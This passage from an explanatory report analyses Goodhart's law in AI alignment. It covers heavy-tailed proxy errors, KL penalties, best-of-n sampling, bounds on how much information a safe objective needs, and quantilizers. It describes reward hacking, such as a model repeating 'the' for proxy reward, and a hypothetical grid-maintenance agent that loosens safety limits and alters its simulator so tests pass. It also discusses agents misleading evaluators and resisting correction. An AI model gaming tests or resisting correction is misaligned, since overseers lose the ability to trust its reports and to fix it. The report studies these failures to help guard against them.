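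If a policy raises its average score by c by making outputs that score about t more likely, its KL divergence from the original policy is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more likely it has made those outputs. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and a gain of 100 requires about 100 nats however large t is.

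The result carries over to language models because a model builds text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some way of choosing tokens. If the true score has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same expected true score. The proxy return can therefore be enormous while the true return barely changes, so a KL penalty can fail as a safeguard.

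But this proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might allow the true score to rise too. They expect worse results when the divergence is capped, since a policy can then raise its average reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, without hacking more often. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a reward that added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with extra instances of "the". Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The bonus was artificial, and clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

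Best-of-n sampling can't exploit rare outputs as easily, because it needs about a billion samples to find an output with a one-in-a-billion probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the proxy reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, the proxy reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). For this class of tails, that rules out huge proxy rewards at tiny KL divergence, but the true score can still return to its average as n grows.

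Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. In most cases, the true score had twice the standard deviation of the error, so it accounted for most of the variation in the proxy among ordinary samples. With normal errors, the selected sample's true score kept rising as n increased. With log-normal or Student's t errors, it usually rose at first but began to fall after 100 to 1,000 samples.

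### Four outcomes

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts these results into four outcomes. It gives the proxy equation in two inconsistent forms, which in this report's notation are U = V + X and V = U + X. The first matches the paper's calculations.

| Outcome | As the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Proxy and true score stay positively correlated among selected outputs, and the true score approaches its maximum | Power-law true score with a lighter-tailed error |
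| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the true score still approaches its maximum | Independent normal true score and error, with the error variance smaller |
| Weak | The expected true score stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded true score with independent exponential or power-law errors |
| Strong | The expected true score approaches its minimum | Errors that are largest for the worst outputs |

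*On Goodhart's law* had defined the terms differently, using "weak" when the correlation among the top scores is near zero and "strong" when it is negative. The case of a bounded true score with power-law errors is strong in this earlier sense but weak in the later one, because the true score returns to its average rather than its minimum.

The correlation is negative because power-law errors that exceed a higher threshold exceed it by more on average. When P(X > x) = 1/x³, errors above x average 1.5x. To pass a threshold of 10, a broken program needs an error of at least 10, so the broken programs that pass have an average score of 15. A working program needs an error of at least 9, so the working programs that pass average 14.5, with 13.5 from the error and 1 for working. Among the programs that pass, a higher score is therefore slight evidence that a program is broken.

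For power-law errors, *On Goodhart's law* suggests as a rough rule that a designer shouldn't keep a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and true score. The smallest share is then the top 49 per cent for a correlation of 0.9, and still the top 14 per cent for 0.99. The rule is much too cautious for normal errors, where a proxy with either correlation could remain useful however strict the selection.

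### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails don't protect a proxy whose errors depend on the true score. For normal distributions with Var(V) = a, Var(X) = b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected true score per unit of proxy score approaches

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c).

They assume that V varies more than X, which guarantees a positive result, but without that assumption the result can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of proxy score lowers the expected true score by 0.25, so strong enough selection can push the expected true score arbitrarily low. This failure is easy to detect because, with normal distributions, the expected true score changes linearly with the proxy score, so the two are already negatively correlated among ordinary outputs.

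Other kinds of dependence are hard to see at first. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This proxy scores the best and worst outputs perfectly, so it is more accurate than one with the same noise everywhere. But an exceptional output can reach the threshold only on merit, while a mediocre one can still reach it by luck. As the threshold rises, the expected true score of the outputs that pass tends to 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because large normal errors are so rare that nearly all the mediocre outputs that pass have V close to 1. With the same noise everywhere, the expected true score would grow without limit.

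| Share of outputs kept | True score, noise everywhere | True score, noise only for middling outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Top millionth | 2.21 | 0.56 |

The ranking of the two proxies reverses as selection gets stronger. So removing errors from part of a proxy can make it worse, much as correcting the reward for one room but not another misled the cleaning robot.

Majka and El-Mhamdi have a different reversal, in which the error with the *lighter* tail does worse. Their true score is exponential with mean 1, and very large errors occur almost only when the true score is close to zero. Over all outputs, the error follows a power law with scale η and shape b, where a larger b means a lighter tail. When the proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the expected true score is about

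(η/m)^(b−1).

With η = 1 and m = 10, it is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. If a designer sets the same threshold for both proxies, the one with the lighter-tailed error does a hundred times worse.

That comparison, however, puts more optimisation pressure on the lighter-tailed proxy. The share of outputs that pass the threshold is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so it is a hundred times smaller for that proxy. If the designer keeps the top 1 per cent of outputs under each proxy, the expected true score is about 0.01 in both cases. The example shows how dependence can drive the true score to its minimum, but it reverses the ranking only when the designer compares raw scores.

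Dependence between the error and the true score can also do unlimited harm without affecting the usual measures of accuracy. *On Goodhart's law* constructs errors that average zero and have the same variance at every true score, but have heavier tails when the true score is lower. Strong selection on the proxy then drives the expected true score towards minus infinity. An audit that compared the proxy's bias and variance on good and bad outputs would find no difference.

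Gui and colleagues found a simple version with normal errors. If the noise is independent of everything except the true score, and its variance is greatest at one particular true score, best-of-n eventually selects outputs with that score. In their simulations, proxies that were noisiest for the worst outputs could end up below random selection, and one failing proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the damage starts if answers are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers have a higher average score, but the scores of wrong ones are more spread out. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

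n = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the proxy fails at about 7 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, it fails at about 270,000. A designer has good reason to prefer the second proxy, even though both eventually fail.

### Measuring the tails of real reward models

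Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

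Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by only 0.03, whereas the gains in their theorem require little divergence. But they could search only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and they measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. A light-tailed reward suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it, because a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel out a heavy-tailed true score.

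Later work gives reasons to be careful with such tests. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the scores that a toxicity classifier gave to text from four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to make the tail much heavier, raising a standard index of heaviness by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The scores also looked heavy-tailed as probabilities, but not after Zhou converted them to log-odds. Zhou notes that the 2024 tests of reward models did not include a check of whether the estimates stayed stable as the cut-off for the tail changed.

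Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so replacing every positive score with its logarithm selects the same outputs, even though it can turn a heavy tail into a light one. The tail of the raw scores therefore doesn't show whether best-of-n is safe. The tail matters more in training with a KL penalty, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates reward tails separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses to each, and finds that they range from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the paper first maps rewards into the range from 0 to 1 and uses "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum.

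The most useful measurement is how often the top-scoring answers are right, which doesn't require knowing the tail's shape. Gui and colleagues measured this for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in a code-generation task. In one of them, which used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 16.5 percentage points less likely to give a correct one than choosing at random. So a reward model can have unremarkable tails on chat-like text and still favour wrong answers on other tasks.

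These measurements also cover only a limited range of optimisation strength, and no analysis can make up for that. Two proxies can give identical results in every test and still diverge under slightly stronger optimisation. Best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/n of the scores, so 32 responses per prompt provide almost no information about what happens at n = 10,000.

### Whether manipulation behaves like noise

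The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy welcomed the attempt to study the problem mathematically but objected to the assumption of independence. A proxy usually works in the ordinary circumstances that led people to choose it and fails in others. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike models of people far outnumber real people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally a good guide to its quality, but stops being one if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy doesn't expect the resulting errors to look anything like independent random noise.

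*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* itself calls independence a "really strong" assumption and expects real cases to violate it. For example, more ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, so their true scores and errors become extreme together. Dependence may sometimes help, since a formal proof can be both excellent and easy to check. The post also warns that training a neural network differs from keeping the outputs that pass a threshold. Kwa and colleagues later found that the open reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, and suggested that dependence explains why OpenAI had still seen over-optimisation.

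In the comments under the post, a co-author defended independence as a first approximation. A plan's rating can be raised by features that make the plan better, such as a solution to a real technical problem, or by features that don't, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone. The most extreme errors might come from tricking the evaluator into typing a very large number into the rating box, which needn't have much to do with the plan's quality.

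This defence works best for flaws that don't affect quality, such as a reward model's bias towards certain words, and is much weaker for manipulation. A plan that succeeds by deceiving its evaluator probably has flaws that the evaluator would otherwise penalise, in which case the largest errors occur on the worst plans. This kind of dependence can take the true score below its starting average, which independent errors never do. A designer who ranks proxies by the size or the tail of their errors on ordinary outputs is therefore relying on the optimiser not to find manipulative outputs.

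## The argument that only a nearly exact objective survives

Pessimists about Goodhart's law think that an objective must be exactly or almost exactly right to stay safe under strong enough optimisation. If so, there would be little point in ranking flawed objectives. Their case began as an informal argument about search, and a theorem published in 2026 supports it, based on how much information a safe objective must contain.

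### Goodhart's curse

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name *Goodhart's curse* for the informal argument. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, starts with an auction. Suppose an item is worth $10 to everyone, and the bidders' estimates of its value are right on average. The winner probably overestimated it. Similarly, when one person estimates the value of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is called the *optimiser's curse*.

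The curse can be much worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, one of the losing actions gets the highest estimate about 90 per cent of the time. Always picking the action with the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for picking at random.

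The same reasoning applies when the estimate is a proxy U and the true value is the true objective V. An AI system that searches for high values of U will tend to find options where U is higher than V. This happens even if the system isn't trying to cheat, because very high values of U are more common among those options. A more powerful system searches more options, so it can find smaller and rarer flaws in U.

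Even if the system treats U as an uncertain estimate and avoids options it is unsure about, the designer still has to define a formal target, T, for U to estimate. As the system learns more, U gets closer to T, but T may still differ from V. Arbital gives the example of a system whose target is whatever human brains want most. While the system knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence and acts cautiously. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that what brains want most is heroin. When people shout "stop", it ignores them because their objections no longer give it any information about T. T was wrong from the start, but the system's uncertainty had hidden the error. A designer could try to make the uncertainty permanent, but a system that cautious might never act, and its programmers would then be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that seemed safe.

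Arbital concedes that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions under which the curse occurs. In a counterexample it gives from Scott Garrabrant, proxy and true scores are normally distributed and positively correlated, and picking the option with the highest proxy score is still the best strategy. The theorems about light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors have since established some of these conditions.

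Gordon Worley drew a broader conclusion in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019). Some alignment methods have an AI system infer people's values from their behaviour and then optimise the inferred values. In others, a person selects the system whose observed behaviour looks best. Both kinds of method optimise an observable proxy for what people want, so Worley expects them to fail in the limit of strong optimisation. He allows that a carefully designed version of debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, might avoid this failure. He doubts that milder optimisation would help unless it kept the deviation from what people want within a finite bound, however strong the system became.

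One reader replied that the optimiser's curse only causes disappointment, since people who optimise get less than they expected but still do better on average than people who don't. The reader admitted that this depends on assumptions about the errors. It holds if the errors have the same distribution for every option, but not in Arbital's example, where the worst actions have the least reliable estimates. An inflated estimate therefore doesn't by itself imply a bad outcome, and Worley doesn't show that actual alignment methods have the harmful kind of error.

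Another reader pointed out that Goodhart's curse also applies to buying apples, and that some designs leave more room for correction than others. If that is right, designers can still rank imperfect methods by how much room they leave. Worley answered that correction takes time and that he expected AI capabilities to grow too fast for people to notice a problem and step in. They disagree about the speed of AI progress, and we can't settle that by appealing to Goodhart's curse.

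### Targets that withstand any pressure

John Wentworth shares the pessimism about ordinary proxies but denies that every target must fail. His example in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) is electronic equipment that might leak secrets by radio. The engineers could ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the equipment's internal signals, but an adversary could still extract information using more complicated statistics. For instance, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the equipment emits its square, the correlation is zero, but the emission still reveals whether the internal signal is 0.

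The engineers could instead make sure that the two signals have zero *mutual information*, which means that knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. No adversary can then learn anything from the radio signal, however much computing power they have. Wentworth calls a formulation this robust the *True Name* of a concept. He wants alignment researchers to look for the True Names of concepts such as goals, optimisation and human values, or of a reliable way of pointing to human values.

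Wentworth acknowledges that people sometimes find robust solutions by accident. In an old story, a Soviet factory made tiny nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and huge ones when they rewarded it for weight. Competition and reputation solved that problem long before economists had a robust mathematical theory of either. But he argues that without a theory, a designer can't tell which parts of a solution are essential or whether it will hold.

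Coming close to the exact target of zero mutual information is also useful. Suppose the secret is one fair coin toss. If the radio signal carries 0.001 bits of information about it, no adversary can guess it correctly more than 51.9 per cent of the time. If the signal carries 0.1 bits, the limit is 68.4 per cent. Engineers who measure the right quantity can therefore rank imperfect designs by guarantees that hold under unlimited pressure. The guarantees cover only the radio signal, though, and don't stop an adversary from planting a microphone. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure for human values.

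### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a formal version of the pessimistic view. It studies *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. The agent is assumed to have a perfect model of its environment and to choose the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

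They define catastrophe using two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or the true reward. An example is a neural network with random weights controlling a robot, which will probably fall over and lie there. The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve, roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the system.

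An *uninformed reward* is a proxy that contains no such information, such as a network with random weights that scores camera images. A superintelligent robot maximising this score would rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score highest. The *primordial value* is the best average true reward from optimising an uninformed reward. Marklund and colleagues consider situations where it is close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They set a threshold between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic.

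Suppose a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get any of them accepted. A very capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the code still passed. Both changes raise its reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The grid's owner can correct any flaw they find in the reward, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible flaws to rule out in advance.

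The theorem also depends on *attainability*. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. To reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

d(threshold, baseline) ÷ (highest attainability of any outcome).

Here d(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The baseline is generally slightly above the primordial value, and equals it if every outcome has a true reward of 0 or 1. Any fixed-length message or data set from which the agent constructs the proxy must contain at least as many bits as the proxy carries.

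Suppose one outcome in a hundred is good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are worth 0, so the baseline is 0.01. Let the threshold be 0.5 and the attainability of each outcome be one in a billion. Then

d(0.5, 0.01) = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) = 2.33,

and the proxy needs at least 2.33 billion bits.

Suppose all the outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to specify the proxy without knowing which group that is, so the proxy has to cover all of them. For the true reward to average 0.5, the outcome that scores highest on the proxy must be good in half of the groups. A random choice would be good in one group out of a hundred, and raising this to one in two takes at least 2.33 bits per group.

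The same inequality limits how well a proxy with less information can perform.

| Information about the true reward | Highest possible average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.0101 |
| 1 million bits | 0.0139 |
| 100 million bits | 0.066 |
| 1 billion bits | 0.28 |
| 2.33 billion bits | 0.50 |

A proxy with a thousand bits of information and one with a million bits both end far below the threshold of 0.5. The extra information raises the limit on performance by less than 0.004, so a designer who only wants to avoid catastrophe has almost no reason to prefer the million-bit proxy.

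It may still be possible to rank the two proxies. If each is the true reward times a small weight, plus the same random noise, the one with the larger weight ranks at least as high under the mixing result. This ranking holds in the limit of strong optimisation, but every proxy in the ranking may lead to a catastrophe.

### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also proved that a crude proxy can be useful to a sufficiently limited agent, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts with a random choice among the best uninformed policies. It then maximises λ times the proxy return, minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so λ measures optimisation pressure. As long as some of the starting policies might turn out to be better than others, then for any limit on the number of bits the designer can provide, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ above zero that produce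 a higher average true return than the contemporary value.

The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent noise. Reducing η makes the amount of information as small as the designer likes. As λ rises from zero, the average true return initially increases at a rate of

η × average variance of the true return among the starting policies.

If this variance is 0.04, each small increase in λ raises the true return by 0.004 times that increase when η = 0.1, and by 0.008 times when η = 0.2. The more informative proxy is therefore clearly better under light pressure. But the theorem guarantees only that some gain exists, which may be tiny, and does not establish how far λ can rise before the gain disappears.

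### What the bound assumes

The requirement of billions of bits depends on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned that a blackout in one city is bad would then learn nothing about a blackout in the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes form known clusters. The true reward is the same throughout a cluster and independent between clusters. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of clusters instead of single outcomes.

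They argue that clustering is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case where the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cluster is no easier to reach than any one of its members. But suppose that the result of each action is certain, and that each cluster contains a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a billion. There is then a 63 per cent chance that the agent can reach a given cluster, and the bound drops from 2.33 billion bits to 3.7 bits. The theorem no longer rules out that a four-bit proxy would be safe, though this doesn't prove that it would be.

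The dispute is therefore about how well knowledge of people's values generalises. The bound is no obstacle if a few broad kinds of outcome, such as a world much like today's, are reliably acceptable and easy to reach. It may be a severe obstacle if small differences between outcomes can unpredictably make them good or terrible.

Even 2.33 billion bits may be obtainable, since that is only about 290 megabytes, but the bits have to be about the true reward. A person's choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so a designer relying on these choices alone would need more than two billion of them. Text written by people also contains information about their values, though nobody knows how much.

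Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement is much larger, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out some good outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. If only one outcome in a million were good, instead of one in a hundred, the worked example would require about 9 billion bits. The formula would require terabytes per outcome only if good outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

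The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. If the designer could wait to see which of the billion groups was attainable, the bound would fall to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the proxy as the agent works. The designer could respond to the agent's actions and answer its questions about outcomes it was unsure of. They do not establish when this would prevent a catastrophe. Goodhart's curse is relevant here too, because the designer has to specify the updating rule, and a capable agent could exploit its errors or influence the designer's answers.

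The bound doesn't apply to objectives that score actions. An objective that rewards the grid's coding agent only for doing nothing contains no information about the true reward, but it preserves the contemporary value, so it is safer than the million-bit proxy in the table, though useless. An objective that rewards an agent for imitating people's actions is more useful. However, Marklund and colleagues point out that much of the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things that people don't know how to do. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can reward an agent for curing it only by scoring the outcome.

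Real agents also have incomplete knowledge and search a finite number of options, and designers can limit the search further. Goldilocks' law covers very light optimisation pressure, and the bound covers perfect optimisation. Real choices of proxy fall between these two cases, where neither result determines which proxy is better.

### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that designers can't know in advance how strongly a proxy can be optimised before it fails. They first reject the *objective satisfaction assumption*, the belief that a trained model fully satisfies its training objective. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data differ from the situations the model will face in use, and training stops before finding the best solution available. The training objective is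 also only a proxy for what the developer wants. For these reasons, the trained model's behaviour always differs somewhat from what the developer intended.

The effect of strong optimisation depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, especially in the tails. Developers can't calculate this distribution without a formula for the true objective, which they don't have. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance when the proxy will fail. They consider it plausible that further optimisation will do harm by default, because the errors can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained.

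They also expect capable agents to resist correction, because correction would keep them from achieving high proxy scores. If so, developers who find the breaking point by passing it may be unable to go back. Maier and colleagues therefore call for a limit on how far general-purpose AI is optimised. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it cannot be optimised further.

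The claim about the breaking point is convincing if it means that developers can't calculate where that point is. People can still judge samples of a model's behaviour without a formula, so they can measure whether true quality is rising at the current level of optimisation. But those measurements can't show what happens under stronger optimisation.

The claim that harm is the default has weaker support. As Maier and colleagues note, the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. Also, not all the training errors they list make matters worse. For example, stopping before training finds the best solution reduces the optimisation pressure on the proxy, which is the remedy they recommend.

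That remedy also has the problem it is meant to solve, because developers who don't know where the breaking point is can't know how large their safety margin is. They could raise the limit in small steps and check the model after each one, which would detect a gradual decline but might detect a sudden one too late. They can still make some comparisons without knowing the breaking point, because the mixing result holds wherever the two proxies break.

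### Whether small errors in values are catastrophic

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether an AI system's values have to be almost perfect. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions after long reflection depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore span a range, and a system with values inside that range would lead to a future no worse, on average, than one shaped by other people's values. The important question is whether training can get close enough, and Grace points out that nobody knows how close it needs to get.

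Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He argued that leaving out a single component, such as boredom, might produce a future that repeats one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write values down from memory, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Neural networks trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. If they learn values as well as they learn faces, the remaining errors may be small.

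A short calculation supports Grace when the proxy score of every available option is within ε of its true score. The proxy can then overrate the option the optimiser selects by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε, so the selected option's true score is within 2ε of the best possible. A proxy with a maximum error of 0.01 therefore has a better guarantee than one with a maximum error of 0.1, even in the strong-optimisation limit.

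The guarantee doesn't apply if errors are small in most cases but large in a few. A reward model might score ordinary situations almost perfectly, yet give its highest score to a situation where someone has tampered with the sensors to make everything look fine. The comparison with faces doesn't address this problem, because a network that generates realistic faces imitates examples. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest can produce a pattern nobody would recognise as a face.

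Even similar human values may lead to very different futures if people pursue them far enough. A passage quoted in AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike in many ways, but at the extreme classical utilitarians seek bliss while negative utilitarians seek nothingness. This example casts doubt on the idea that a small difference in values must have small effects. It is a weaker objection to Grace's comparison with a future shaped by other people, because those people might take their values to extremes too.

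Grace also doubts that developers will build systems that maximise anything so single-mindedly. If maximising a slightly wrong objective leads to bad results, customers have a reason to prefer systems that pursue their goals in more limited and predictable ways. Grace acknowledges that this incentive is imperfect, because some of the harm may fall on people other than the customers.

### Whether an agent has to maximise its evaluations

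Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, denies that a safe system needs an objective that can withstand adversarial search. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls such robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". His argument depends on the difference between wanting something and wanting a high evaluation of it. Suppose an agent cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks its plan will produce. It doesn't care about diamonds and has a reason to look for plans that mislead the person. Turner thinks designers should avoid creating agents with this motive, instead of trying to build an evaluator that no agent can fool.

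A programmer who wants only to pass the company's tests will exploit a flaw in them, while one who wants the software to work will regard the same trick as a failure. Her idea of working software may be imprecise, but she has no reason to look for programs that would fool her, because they wouldn't work. If training can produce an agent like her, the reward only has to be right often enough, in the situations that arise during training, to produce the right motives, rather than right for every conceivable plan.

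This would change how designers compare rewards. A reward with a serious loophole that the agent never encounters in training could be safer than one with a minor loophole that it often exploits, because exploiting the minor one trains the agent to look for loopholes. Designers who rank the two rewards by the results of maximising them exactly could therefore get the order wrong.

Turner's argument leaves open whether training will produce the right motives. An agent that sincerely wants working software, but has a slightly wrong idea of what that means, might still sacrifice things its idea leaves out. The bound on consequentialist objectives also applies whatever the agent's motives, as long as its behaviour amounts to maximising a fixed score of outcomes and the other assumptions hold. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed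 weights, and that such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything. They leave it to future work to determine whether the model still behaves as if it were.

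## Ranking objectives by how much optimisation they tolerate

If a designer can limit optimisation, the proxy doesn't need to withstand every level of it. One proxy can then count as safer than another if it can be optimised further before the true objective suffers. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks law shows that a crude proxy can help if it is optimised lightly enough, but the law doesn't give a limit. Other methods do, as long as the designer has a trusted policy to start from or knows roughly how inaccurate the proxy is.

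### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to an agent that maximises its objective. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by proxy score and chooses at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It imitates the trusted distribution when q = 1 and approaches the distribution's highest-scoring action as q shrinks towards zero.

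Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the distribution and scales it up to fill the whole, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. Suppose one in a million programs from a trusted source would delete the company's data. Choosing from the top 1 per cent raises that chance to at most one in 10,000, even if the destructive programs get the highest proxy scores. A KL budget doesn't provide this protection when proxy scores are heavy-tailed.

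Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. Each output has n chances of being drawn, so expected harm grows at most n-fold. But the quantilizer achieves a higher proxy score for the same guarantee. The best of 100 samples outranks 99.0 per cent of outputs on average, while a random choice from the top 1 per cent outranks 99.5 per cent. As the online post *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that, for a given limit on how much likelier any action can become, no strategy has a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer.

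To compare proxies, we also need a measure of their errors. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true score into the proxy score and a hidden part that the proxy misses. If the proxy never underrates actions, and overrates them by k on average under the trusted distribution, then the quantilizer's expected true score is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q.

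For example, let proxy scores be uniform between 0 and 1 under the trusted distribution. The top fraction q has an average proxy score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true score is 1 − q/2 − k/q.

| Share of actions kept | Guarantee if k = 0.005 | Guarantee if k = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10 per cent | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Top 0.1 per cent | −4.00 | 0.95 |
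| Top 0.001 per cent | −499 | −4.00 |

The guarantee is highest at q = √(2k), so the best q is 10 per cent for the first proxy and 1 per cent for the second. Reducing the average error by a factor of 100 therefore lets the designer select ten times more strictly. As selection becomes stricter than the best q for each proxy, its guarantee falls without limit.

These figures depend on knowing k, which is hard to measure when most of it comes from rare disasters. An action that occurs once in a million times and loses 10,000 points adds 0.01 to k. An audit of 10,000 ordinary actions would have a 99 per cent chance of missing it, yet with q = 0.01 the action could lose one point on average. Another post, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes testing the proxy on data held back from training and using the result to set the limit on optimisation, but acknowledges that such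 data cover only outcomes people can evaluate.

The assumption that the proxy never underrates actions also matters. Suppose one action in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and another, equally common, has a hidden cost of 1,000. These cancel out under the trusted distribution, so k is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might exclude the beneficial action and make the harmful one 100 times as likely, which would lose 100 points on average. Carey proved that when hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

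MIRI also mentions a problem with repeated choices. If an agent chooses separately from the top 10 per cent at each step, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely after three steps and 10²⁰ times as likely after 20. The designer can avoid this by applying the limit to whole plans instead of single actions, but then needs a trusted distribution of plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using demonstrations by human players as the trusted distribution. The proxies were easy to game. For instance, one rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it fell over. The quantilizers achieved higher true scores than the maximisers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

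### Correlated proxies

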